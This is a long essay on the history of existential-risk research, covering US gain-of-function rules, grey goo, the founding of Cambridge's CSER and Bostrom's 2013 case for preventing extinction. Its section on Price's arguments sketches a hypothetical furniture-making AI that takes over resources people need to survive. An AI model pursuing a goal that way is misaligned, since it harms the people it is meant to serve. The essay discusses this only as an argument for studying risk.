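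In 2011 Fouchier described his engineered flu virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By 2015 he was arguing that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly in people. This put him in an awkward position, because the same argument makes the experiments less useful for surveillance. If only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains are dangerous to humans, the risk from the experiments falls to a quarter, which is still very large on the critics' figures, but three out of four warnings based on them are false alarms. Fouchier answered that animal experiments can teach basic biology without carrying over exactly to humans, as mouse experiments do in immunology. This is a fair defence of the work as basic science, but a weaker defence of the claim that it improves surveillance.

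### US policy up to 2026

The funding pause lasted until 2017, when the first Trump administration let the research resume provided a government panel weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous experiments. The Biden administration issued a broader framework in 2024. According to Reason (2025), critics complained throughout that these rules failed to restrict the riskiest work.

By then the Covid-19 pandemic, and the unresolved argument over whether it began in a laboratory, had made the subject political. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and NIH began terminating and suspending projects the following month. The replacement rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. They ban federal funding for work that could make a biological agent more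 harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other outcomes, if this "could result in significant negative societal consequences". They also rule out reviving extinct pathogens and creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. An independent body will review borderline projects, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

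Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens or on the idea of pandemic potential. The new policy applies to any agent and asks scientists to judge the consequences, which leaves much to interpretation. Lipsitch, who had argued for tighter control for more than a decade, thought it might be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American microbiologists' society told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities rather than risk prohibiting useful research.

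The ban does not stop privately funded experiments. Stopping those would take an act of Congress. Funding agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to explain how they would apply the policy. Late that month, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* page of regulatory changes still listed the affected NIH research as paused until the agency set its own requirements.

### Why fear of grey goo faded

Molecular nanotechnology never had an equivalent of the ferret experiments. Chemists doubted it from early on. In 2001 Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* that a machine for placing single atoms would have fingers too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. They argued in print again in 2003 without resolving the disagreement.

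In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology, partly because newspapers were writing about grey goo. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) discussed self-copying machines in an annex. The working group found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in building them among mainstream scientists or companies. It considered the subject a distraction. The group was worried about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes, because a substance that is harmless in bulk may behave differently in the body as tiny particles. It wanted regulators to treat them as new chemicals, and factories and laboratories to avoid releasing them until more was known.

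Drexler changed his position the same year. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that nobody would need free-roaming replicators, because a desktop factory could do the work with parts that were useless outside it. They added that a machine that could live off the natural environment would be much harder to design and have no commercial purpose. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He still believed that molecular manufacturing would work, and he and Phoenix warned that people might use it to mass-produce weapons.

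Laboratories could test for toxicity, unlike grey goo. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues reported in *Nature Nanotechnology* that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage when injected into the abdomens of mice. This kind of finding matters a great deal to factory workers, but toxic particles can't multiply, so they have no obvious way to cause extinction. As toxicity came to dominate the discussion, nanotechnology became an ordinary problem of industrial safety.

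None of this refuted the older fear. The US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would be able to do. The participants at Oxford in 2008 seem to have accepted Drexler's revision, since they worried much more about nanotechnology weapons than about an accident. The fear of weapons probably faded because of the lack of progress in the field, at a time when AI and genetic engineering were advancing quickly.

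### What people had heard

Most of the public had no settled view of either technology. The pollster Peter D. Hart ran a series of telephone surveys for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, usually with about 1,000 American adults. In 2006, 30 percent had heard "a lot" or "some" about nanotechnology and 42 percent had heard nothing. In 2008, despite heavy government spending and many new products, 24 percent had heard a lot or some and 49 percent had heard nothing.

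Synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, was even less well known. In 2008 only 9 percent had heard a lot or some about it, and 67 percent had heard nothing. Awareness rose to 22 percent in 2009 and 26 percent in 2010, when the geneticist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a genome made in the laboratory. In January 2013, with a smaller sample of 804, it was 23 percent. The dispute over the bird flu experiments took place between the last two surveys and had no visible effect on awareness, though someone could easily have read about the experiments without connecting them with the term "synthetic biology". In the European Union, a 2010 Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people found that 17 percent had heard of synthetic biology and a little under half had heard of nanotechnology.

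People who had heard little about nanotechnology were not especially frightened of it. Terre Satterfield and colleagues (2009) pooled 22 surveys, mostly from North America and Europe, and found that people who expected more benefit than harm outnumbered those who expected more harm by about three to one, while 44 percent were unsure. The Hart surveys did not measure fear of extinction. The closest evidence comes from Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie (2004), who asked 1,536 Americans which of five possible dangers of nanotechnology was most important to avoid. About a third chose the loss of privacy, and only about one in eight chose the uncontrolled spread of self-copying robots.

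## The Cambridge centre, 2012 to 2014

In the summer of 2011, the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype. Tallinn told him that he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds, and that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases kills roughly a quarter of people in rich countries, so his estimate was very high, though he says he is not always so pessimistic. Price (2013) described the ride in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, published in the *New York Times*. He had heard of the intelligence explosion before, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with a career in software.

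Tallinn also spoke that year at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute had helped to start. According to Gizmodo, he warned that individuals and small groups with powerful technologies increasingly determine the future, and that society is "quite incompetent" at predicting the consequences.

Price was moving to Cambridge to take up a professorship named after Bertrand Russell. He already knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, and thought he could be a "catalyst" between Rees, Tallinn and their circles. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, and in the spring of 2012 the three of them began to plan a research centre.

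In April a two-sentence LessWrong post, *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, announced that CSER had joined the existing groups and said its output would depend "hugely on who they pick to run the thing". One reader worried about Bostrom's involvement because the same few people might carry the same blind spots from one institute to the next. Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute disagreed. He expected that without someone like Bostrom, a university department would drift towards seeking status and funding and do almost nothing useful.

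By June the founders were calling their venture the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) printed their statement, in which they admitted that the seriousness of the dangers was "difficult to assess". Bostrom was one of five outside advisers. The others included the philosopher David Chalmers, the Harvard geneticist George Church and the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded FLI two years later. The Cambridge advisers included David Spiegelhalter, a statistician who worked on the public understanding of risk. There was some overlap with Oxford, but most of the advisers worked elsewhere.

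### Gorillas and furniture factories

The university announced the proposed centre on 25 November 2012 under the title "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future". The "last invention" is Good's ultraintelligent machine. Most of the announcement is about AI, and it covers biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change in part of a single sentence.

Price used gorillas to explain how a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. He told the University of Cambridge that gorillas are dying out because humans control the environment and arrange it to suit themselves, and that this would happen even if nobody wished gorillas harm. If machines came to control the environment better than people do, people could end up in the gorillas' position.

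The comparison deals well with the objection that a machine would have no motive to hurt anyone. Its obvious gap is that gorillas did not design human beings, while the people who build a machine can choose its goals, at least in principle. Price partly answers this in his essay with what he calls "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals. His example is a furniture-making machine that takes over resources people need to survive. As with the calculating device in Bostrom's 2002 scenario, the designers chose the goal and still got a disaster, because they left out something too obvious to mention. The example doesn't show how often this would happen with a real machine, or whether anyone would notice in time.

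Price also argued that such machines were possible. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal, run on very little energy and arise by mutation and natural selection, and he thought it would be surprising if evolution had reached the maximum possible intelligence under those conditions. Yet the level it reached has hardly changed for many thousands of years, and human dominance depends on it. Price compared that level to Mount Fuji, a peak on which everyone has always lived. Engineers work under different constraints from evolution, so they might build something that does what a brain does, but faster and better. The mountain would then no longer be the highest in the landscape, or its shape might change.

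Critics could reply that AI had a poor record, or that nobody knows what intelligence is. Price advised ignoring the problem of definition and looking at what intelligence does, which is mainly to give humans more control over their surroundings than other animals have. A machine might be much better at that even if it never wrote philosophy or appreciated a sunset. Price also asked those who thought AI would stall to say where. If a machine could match a fish, or an early mammal, what did evolution do next that no machine could ever do? He had no idea what a plausible answer would be.

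This is a good argument that disaster is possible, and it doesn't depend on knowing how to build the machine. It gives no probability and only a vague date, which Price put at "this or the next century". He had not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn was in the taxi, but he saw no good grounds for confidence that people would come through the change reasonably well. He asked for a small share of the university's intellectual effort. Tallinn compared this to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even when a crash is unlikely. But nobody in 2012 could show that a research centre would make AI safer, whereas decades of accidents have shown that seat belts save lives.

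Rees worried more about biology. He had offered bets that a biological disaster would kill about a million people within a few years, and often said it could come by error or by terror. Price met a Cambridge zoologist who also feared designer bacteria but found the danger from AI far-fetched. The founders all believed that institutions neglect unlikely disasters. Rees told the World Economic Forum (2014) that governments and corporations were "in denial" about new risks that were unlikely but would be catastrophic.

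### "A bit flakey"

During early planning, Price remarked to Rees that some of the subjects they wanted to study had a poor reputation and seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important. Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that from then on they thought of the centre as a "reputational counterweight". They would use the standing of Cambridge and of their distinguished supporters to make the study of neglected dangers more respectable.

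In the November announcement, Price reasoned that scientists avoid a subject that sounds like science fiction because their colleagues may think less of them. As a result, nobody competent checks whether the danger is real, and the lack of serious work makes the subject look even less respectable. He therefore described ridicule as "an additional danger", on top of any danger from the technology itself. He later called this a "reputation trap".

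Scientists usually escape such traps eventually. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren faced considerable scepticism before other doctors accepted that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and they eventually won a Nobel Prize. The delay harmed patients, but the mistake could be corrected. If scientists wrongly dismiss a danger that could end humanity, they may not get the chance to correct themselves. This argument applies even to a danger that is probably imaginary, because it supports investigating the danger without assuming what researchers will find.

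That is also its weakness. Anyone can claim that some experiment will destroy the world, and the worse the imagined disaster, the stronger the case for investigating it seems, so someone still has to choose which claims to take up. CSER's founders conceded in a later grant application that far more fringe ideas have failed than have won out. Price's favourite example, cold fusion, is not encouraging, because it still supplies no one with power. It is the claim that nuclear reactions can take place near room temperature, and most physicists had dismissed it soon after 1989. Price had followed it since 2011, and in 2015 he wrote that fraud and measurement error were looking less and less likely as explanations for a reactor built by the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi.

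The reputations of Rees and Price could get people to consider whether technology might cause human extinction, but they were not evidence either way. Rees was famous for cosmology and Price for the philosophy of physics, and Price readily said that he was no expert on AI.

### How the Terminator got in

The only film mentioned in the announcement is *2001: A Space Odyssey*, because Good had advised its director. Within a day or so, many news stories about the centre were referring to the *Terminator* films, in which machines built by the American military turn on humanity. A LessWrong reader checked 16 stories linked in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) and found that 8 had a picture from the films and 11 mentioned them in the text. Only the *New Scientist* story included neither the Terminator nor HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*.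 These 16 stories are a small and haphazard sample, since they were the ones readers happened to link and Google News was listing 119 sources by then.

Some news outlets repeated the Terminator comparison by copying earlier coverage. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* opened with a picture of the Terminator robot and explained Skynet, the rogue computer in the films. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) credited the BBC and said the centre would study robots taking over the world, "Terminator style". A day later, SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess “Terminator” Threat* (2012) reused the BBC's closing joke that the centre would open the next year if humanity lasted that long. Newshub's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* also began with the film.

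Other reporters mentioned HAL instead. Inquirer Technology's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), a news-agency story, refers to HAL, and Legge's *Will machines kill mankind?* (2012), in the *Independent*, refers to both HAL and Will Smith's *I, Robot*. Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012), in *New Scientist*, treats robots as one hazard among several.

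| Report | Leads with | Film references | Other dangers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | AI | *2001*, in passing | Biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate |
| BBC | Robots | *Terminator* | Biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology, climate |
| The Next Web | Robots | *Terminator* | Biotechnology, artificial life, climate |
| SiliconANGLE | Robots | *Terminator* | Biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology, climate |
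| Newshub | AI | *Terminator* | Biotechnology, nuclear war, climate |
| Inquirer Technology | AI | *2001* | None |
| Legge | AI | *2001*, *I, Robot* | None |
| Coghlan | Human-made hazards in general | None | Nuclear war, engineered plagues, climate |

Six of these seven news reports led with machines, as the university had. The emphasis on AI came from Cambridge's press office and from Price, who gave the interviews. Journalists added the robot, and with it the idea of an enemy that hates people, which the gorilla comparison was meant to rule out. Most of the reports quoted Price's remark about "machines that are not malicious" further down the page, and ITPro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* printed the whole gorilla comparison.

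News coverage changed a few details of what the founders had said. Price had told the news agency that because nobody knew how serious the risks were or when they might arrive, "dismissing the concerns is dangerous". The BBC reported that the researchers thought it dangerous to dismiss "a potential robot uprising", which turned a remark about how little was known into something close to a prediction. The founders had not ranked the risks, but SiliconANGLE called the BBC's list, which does not include AI, the "four greatest threats" to humanity. Newshub, citing the Huffington Post, gave a different four greatest threats, including AI and nuclear war.

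Some writers made fun of the centre. In *Waiting for the end of the world*, a *New Statesman* article, Brooks (2012) noted that the world was supposed to end in December 2012 according to Mayan prophecy, and called Rees a "noted doom-monger". Hill based *Robot uprising to be studied*, a column for a local Canadian paper, on the BBC's report. He found three of the dangers perfectly reasonable and wondered whether the fourth, evidently the robots, was "mildly paranoid" or worse. Price had complained about this reaction, which his own publicity had helped to provoke.

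### Did it do any harm?

The founders had wanted the attention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then project manager at FHI and not yet working for CSER, told LessWrong readers that the coverage came from a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" campaign. He was unhappy with an article in the *Sunday Times*, but thought that "even the term getting out there is a positive". Another reader guessed that the number of people who had heard of existential risk must have doubled a few times that day, though nobody measured it.

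Rees sounded less cheerful a few months later in CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), where he wrote that sensational science stories and Hollywood films about the end of the world made it hard to persuade the public that real catastrophes could happen. He did not mention the stories about his own centre. By 2017, Ó hÉigeartaigh had come to a similar view. He told the journalist Richard Sergay that films need a protagonist and a plot, and that thinking in terms of HAL or the Terminator limits people to a small and unrealistic set of scenarios.

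Both were talking about the general public, but Price's aim was to push the subject forward "in the respectable scientific community", where the Terminator headlines seem to have done little damage. After they appeared, Stephen Hawking joined the advisers and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta became a leader of the first big grant application. When research councils later turned CSER down, the applicants blamed the size of the request and the lack of an established discipline, and nobody mentioned the press. People put off by the headlines would not have left much trace. Still, the publicity probably helped more than it hurt, because it made a project with no publications well known in a week.

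### A centre without staff

CSER had no employees either. At the end of November 2012, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that it had published nothing because it did not yet exist "in a practical sense", and that the founders were still looking for seed money. Its founding date therefore depends partly on what counts as founding. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for Britain's 2021 assessment of university research, gives November 2012, the month of the announcement.

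Price contacted FHI soon afterwards about raising money together. FHI made the new centre one of its highest priorities, even though the two could have competed for a small pool of funding. In January 2013 they applied to the European Research Council, a large public funder of academic research, for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and Dasgupta were to lead it. The application got through two rounds of review but failed at the last stage. If it had succeeded, the centre could have hired a full team in the spring of 2014. A second application, to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, also scored well but failed.

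Tallinn kept the project going in the meantime. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* credits his "generous donation" with setting up the centre, without giving a sum. The money paid for lectures, workshops and further grant applications. It also paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI, so that from the summer of 2013 he could manage CSER while keeping his job in Oxford. The university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) hosted the project and provided administrative help. It was an unexpected host for a centre that hoped to study viruses and AI, but Price was a philosopher, and no science department had an obvious claim to the subject.

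The press covered the centre again that year. Rees told a science festival that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford planned to compile a fuller register of existential risks and work out how society could withstand the more credible ones. The Independent put "Stephen Hawking's team" and Bruce Willis in its headline, although Hawking was only an adviser. The NZ Herald described CSER more accurately as "so far a loose coalition of scholars". It also reported that Rees hoped to announce major funding before the end of the year, but the European funding decision went against him.

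CSER gave its first public lecture on 26 February 2014, fifteen months after the announcement. University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* (2014) lists all three founders as speakers and entry as free. The lecture's abstract emphasised the benefits of technology more than the 2012 announcement had, calling them "enormous" provided people could avoid the pitfalls. By then, according to Krakovna, the centre's research areas also included "systemic risks and fragile networks", the danger that a failure in one part of a closely connected system will spread to the rest.

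The centre received money for research in 2015. In March CSER (2015) advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers, and Ó hÉigeartaigh told supporters that the centre could at last begin "full research operations". One planned project, with Dasgupta, would examine how well ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for extreme risks. Another, with the conservation biologist William Sutherland, would adapt the methods ecologists use to spot new environmental threats early. A third would study how to encourage scientists to think about risk without discouraging invention.

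The advertisement asked for a doctorate in a relevant field, and some potential applicants could not tell which fields qualified. Price declined to list them, since good candidates might see connections that the founders had missed. He expected recruits to publish mainly in the journals of their own disciplines and to go on to ordinary academic careers there. This would spread the subject to new departments. It would also reduce the career risk of working on something flakey, because a philosopher who spent three years at CSER would still have publications in philosophy.

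Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who had been working at Google, joined the centre in September 2015, nearly three years after the headlines about robots. Yang Liu, a specialist in decision theory, came from Columbia University the following month. Bonnie Wintle, who had worked on biosecurity and forecasting in Australia, joined in February 2016. By then, Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI to run the centre full time.

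CSER's first large grant started in October 2015. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records an award of $2,744,668 over three years, with Price as director. This was about $915,000 a year, somewhat less than FHI's entire budget in 2014. The same month, University of Cambridge (2015) advertised four more research posts. Ó hÉigeartaigh later told Sergay that conventional funders rarely support work so speculative and interdisciplinary. CSER's experience supports this, since two public research councils had refused to fund it before a private foundation did. The grant covered five subprojects, including a study of whether the culture of science makes researchers slow to examine dangers that seem far-fetched. Price had raised this problem with Rees in the spring of 2012.

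## The argument for studying extinction, 2013

While CSER was still looking for money, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), published in *Global Policy*, made the fullest case for funding such work. It argues that anyone who wants to help humanity as a whole should usually put preventing existential catastrophe ahead of everything else. In the same month, Rees made a shorter case in *Science* for much the same research, but for different reasons.

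### The last one percent

Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the 99 percent war. If only deaths matter, they are right, because 99 times as many people die between the first and second outcomes as between the second and third. But Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Survivors of the 99 percent war could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if its whole possible history were a day, less than a second would have passed.

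Bostrom added that the worst events of the twentieth century barely show on a graph of world population. The world wars, the 1918 influenza and the Holocaust killed tens of millions of people, but the population kept growing. Extinction would be different because nobody would be left to recover.

To compare extinction with other problems, he also assumed that a typical life is worth living, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. Most of what follows depends on the last assumption. He called these assumptions a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and did not try to prove them.

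### A hundred million lives

Suppose that Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, far fewer than the 7 billion alive in 2013. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some project lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. This is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸, which is one chance in a hundred million. The expected gain is the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability:

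10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

The project is therefore worth 100 million lives on average, although it will almost certainly make no difference.

Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out the settlement of space and the possibility of minds that run on computers. Including them, he got at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure had only a 1 percent chance of being correct, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His inputs give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. The error doesn't hurt his argument, since either number is far larger than the good done by any ordinary act, but it shows that the argument depends little on the exact figures.

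He summed up his advice in a rule he called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too. It differs from the better-known "maximin" rule, which is to choose the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so the worst case is extinction whatever anyone does, and following maximin would mean enjoying the present instead of trying to reduce the risk.

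### Dung beetles and snowboarding

A huge problem may still be a poor choice for another researcher if thousands of people already work on it, so Bostrom also argued that academics had neglected extinction. His best-known evidence was a graph of the number of papers on various topics in Scopus, a database of academic publications, in August 2012. Dung beetles and snowboarding each had more papers than human extinction. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called his complaint "amusingly wrong-headed", because somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists. That is a good reason not to fault people for studying dung beetles, but it doesn't explain why so few academics had chosen extinction.

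Such a count depends heavily on the search terms. An online post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction* (2019), repeated the comparison in Google Scholar for work since 2018. Dung beetles had 1,830 results and "human extinction" had 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second figure to 940, and adding several natural dangers, such as supervolcanoes, raised it to 1,180. A different setting for citations reduced the dung beetle count to 1,080, below the count for extinction. But many of the results counted for extinction were unrelated to it, so there were probably still more papers on dung beetles, though not four times as many.

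A bigger difficulty is that the search finds only papers that use the phrase "human extinction". An epidemiologist who models pandemics, or a physicist who studies the smoke from burning cities, may never use it. Bostrom conceded in a footnote that a great deal of research dealt with individual dangers, and that only work on extinction as such was rare. Jehn, Engler and colleagues make the same distinction in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). They found 3,437 documents that used either of the field's two main terms, and warned that the relevant literature is much larger. Governments also spend money on disease control and disarmament, and most of that spending never leads to an academic paper.

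The count does support the narrower claim that very few academics in 2012 studied extinction as a subject in its own right. Jehn and colleagues found only about 10 documents a year around 2010, compared with more than 150 in 2023. FHI and CSER hoped to fill this gap. But a subject can have few papers because people overlook it or because it is hard to study. Dung beetle specialists can examine beetles, whereas extinction researchers had few reliable methods for making progress, according to the 2019 post.

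Bostrom's economic explanation for the neglect is more convincing than his graph. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing towards it, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. Even a world government would have too little incentive, because most of the benefit would go to people not yet born. Bostrom pointed out that those people might be willing to pay astronomical sums for a little more caution now, but they cannot pay people alive today.

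### Rees in *Science*

Rees's editorial, "Denial of Catastrophic Risks", appeared on 8 March 2013. In the opening, which CSER put on its website, he complained that people in rich countries worry too much about plane crashes, possible carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation. He argued that they should worry more about events that have never happened but would devastate the world if they happened even once. He allowed that some of the imagined scenarios might be science fiction, but said others might be "disquietingly real".

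Rees (2013) gave more of his reasons in *We Are In Denial About Catastrophic Risks*, an essay for the website Edge. He argued that human societies have survived storms, earthquakes and disease for thousands of years, which is some reassurance about natural dangers, but that nobody has lived with the new technologies long enough to be similarly reassured about them. His example of denial was the Cold War. President Kennedy estimated that the chance of nuclear war at one stage of the Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one in three and even", but the public learned this only later. No one had asked Rees or other Europeans what odds they would accept. He would have refused a one-in-six chance of a war that killed hundreds of millions, even if the alternative had been a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

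He did not calculate the value of future generations, because the deaths of hundreds of millions of living people were bad enough. His essay also shows that people can be complacent about a risk of one in three. Bostrom's calculations involve much smaller probabilities, and many philosophers doubt that anyone should act on them.

### Pascal's wallet

Bostrom himself wrote one of the best-known illustrations of the problem, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a short dialogue in which a mugger has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 days, compared with the one day Pascal would lose. Pascal can find no flaw in the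 mathematics and hands over his wallet.

The case for cutting the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ multiplies a small chance by a vast reward, a form of reasoning that clearly goes wrong in some other cases. In his 2013 article, Bostrom acknowledged that extremely small chances raised important unresolved issues, but did not address them.

It is surprisingly hard to find a rule that protects Pascal without causing trouble elsewhere. Suppose someone is sure of a good prize and receives a series of offers, each of which slightly lowers the chance of winning but makes the prize enormously larger. Accepting every offer leaves them with almost no chance of an unimaginably large prize. Stopping at any point means turning down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining option is to say that every trade was an improvement but the final position is worse than the first, which hardly makes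 sense. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of these three defects, the first two of which they call "reckless" and "timid". Bostrom's critics therefore can't simply dismiss small probabilities, though the result doesn't prove him right.

A common reply is that work on extinction is more like voting than like paying the mugger. A single vote almost never decides an election, but many people think it worth casting because so much is at stake. An online reference entry also called *Pascal's mugging* makes this comparison, and adds that people sometimes misuse the term for any case with high stakes, however likely the outcome. The comparison is reasonable for a chance of one in a hundred million, but much less so for Bostrom's billionth of a billionth. It is also limited because past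 elections give some idea of how often one vote matters, and there is no such record for research centres.

### People who may never exist

Nearly all of the 10¹⁶ people in the calculation will exist only if humanity survives. Some philosophers accept neutrality, the view that making people happy is good but creating extra happy people adds nothing. On this view, extinction is terrible for everyone it kills, but people who never exist lose nothing, however many of them there would have been. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists neutrality as an objection that may succeed even if the number of future people is astronomical.

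Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to suffer terribly, so they already give some weight to people who might never exist. A defender of neutrality has to explain why the possible misery of such people counts but their possible happiness doesn't.

Bostrom tried to avoid this dispute by listing reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on adding up future lives. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people owed some loyalty to the future of humanity, a shared project that includes science, the arts, a fairer society and the lives of their grandchildren. Extinction would also frustrate many strong wishes of living people and waste what earlier generations handed down. A religious person might add that God would be displeased to see his masterpiece destroyed. Bostrom mentioned one dissenter, James Lenman, who argued that it hardly matters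 when humanity ends, as long as it isn't too soon.

Most people probably accept at least one of these reasons, but none of them requires multiplying by 10¹⁶. Someone committed to Adams's project could want governments to spend a lot on protecting it and still refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in its chances. These reasons broaden the moral support for taking extinction seriously, but that is a much weaker conclusion than maxipok.

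### The lion in the cave

Bostrom admitted that nobody could calculate the risk rigorously, but wrote that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for the century were "fairly typical" among people who had examined the question. He cited, with a caveat, the 19 percent from the 2008 Oxford survey. He also cited the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which used an extinction probability of 0.1 percent a year, or 9.5 percent over a century. But the review used that number to work out how much to discount future benefits, and had not measured the risk.

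Estimates have not become much firmer since. In 2020, Toby Ord put the risk at about one in six over the next hundred years, a figure that ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks involves some guesswork.

Bostrom answered that ignorance is no reason to feel safe. If someone can't tell whether there is a hungry lion in a cave, the cave is unsafe to enter. That is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't show how much a given project would change the risk, which is the number his multiplication requires. He used 10⁻⁸ only as an example and didn't derive it from any real project.

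A project meant to reduce the risk of extinction might raise it instead. Bostrom warned that people could use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or oppressive security services, and that clumsy precautions "could easily be a net increase in existential risk". By his arithmetic, a project that raised the risk by 10⁻⁸ would be as bad as killing 100 million people. A donor therefore needs some reason beyond the size of the stakes to think that a project will do more good than harm.

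### Ten million dangerous centuries

Thorstad accepts Bostrom's assumptions about value, at least for the sake of argument, but objects to the calculation. All 10¹⁶ lives happen only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, it would need to keep the risk of extinction to about two in a million in every century. Many people worried about extinction put the risk for the present century at 15 to 20 percent, roughly 100,000 times higher. A project might well reduce the risk over the next hundred years, but it is unlikely to reduce the risk a million years from now.

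In another paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with a simple model in which the risk is the same in every century. If the risk is 20 percent per century, surviving this century yields five centuries of human life on average, including this one. With a billion people alive at a time, each living for a hundred years, that is five billion lives. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is then worth 50 lives instead of 100 million. Removing the whole 20 percent would gain only one extra century on average, because later centuries would be just as dangerous as before. Oddly, the model also implies that pessimists have less to gain from each percentage point of safety, since they expect the future to be short.

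The standard response is that humanity may be passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". Bostrom gave reasons to expect safer times later, since self-sustaining space colonies would survive a disaster on one planet and fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, the same cut of 10⁻⁸ would be worth about 10 million lives. Thorstad finds the evidence for such a fall weak, but even a 1 percent chance of it would make the cut worth about 100,000 lives. Most of the value then comes from a guess about the far future, which is even harder to check than a guess about this century.

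The correction also weakens the case for spending on biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated that, on their most favourable model, spending $250 billion on biosecurity could save years of life for as little as 12.5 cents to $5 each. When Thorstad allowed for a 20 percent risk of extinction from all causes in each century, the estimate rose to between $50 and $200. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so biosecurity might still be cost-effective, but no longer clearly so.

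### Counting only the living

Bostrom's example is unimpressive if only people already alive are counted. A cut of 10⁻⁸ in the chance that 7 billion people die saves 70 lives on average. But if the risk this century is near 19 percent, much larger cuts may be possible. Lowering it by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average. Thorstad quotes an estimate by GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving 70 million lives would cost $350 billion, so any programme that achieved the one-point cut for less would be better value than bed nets.

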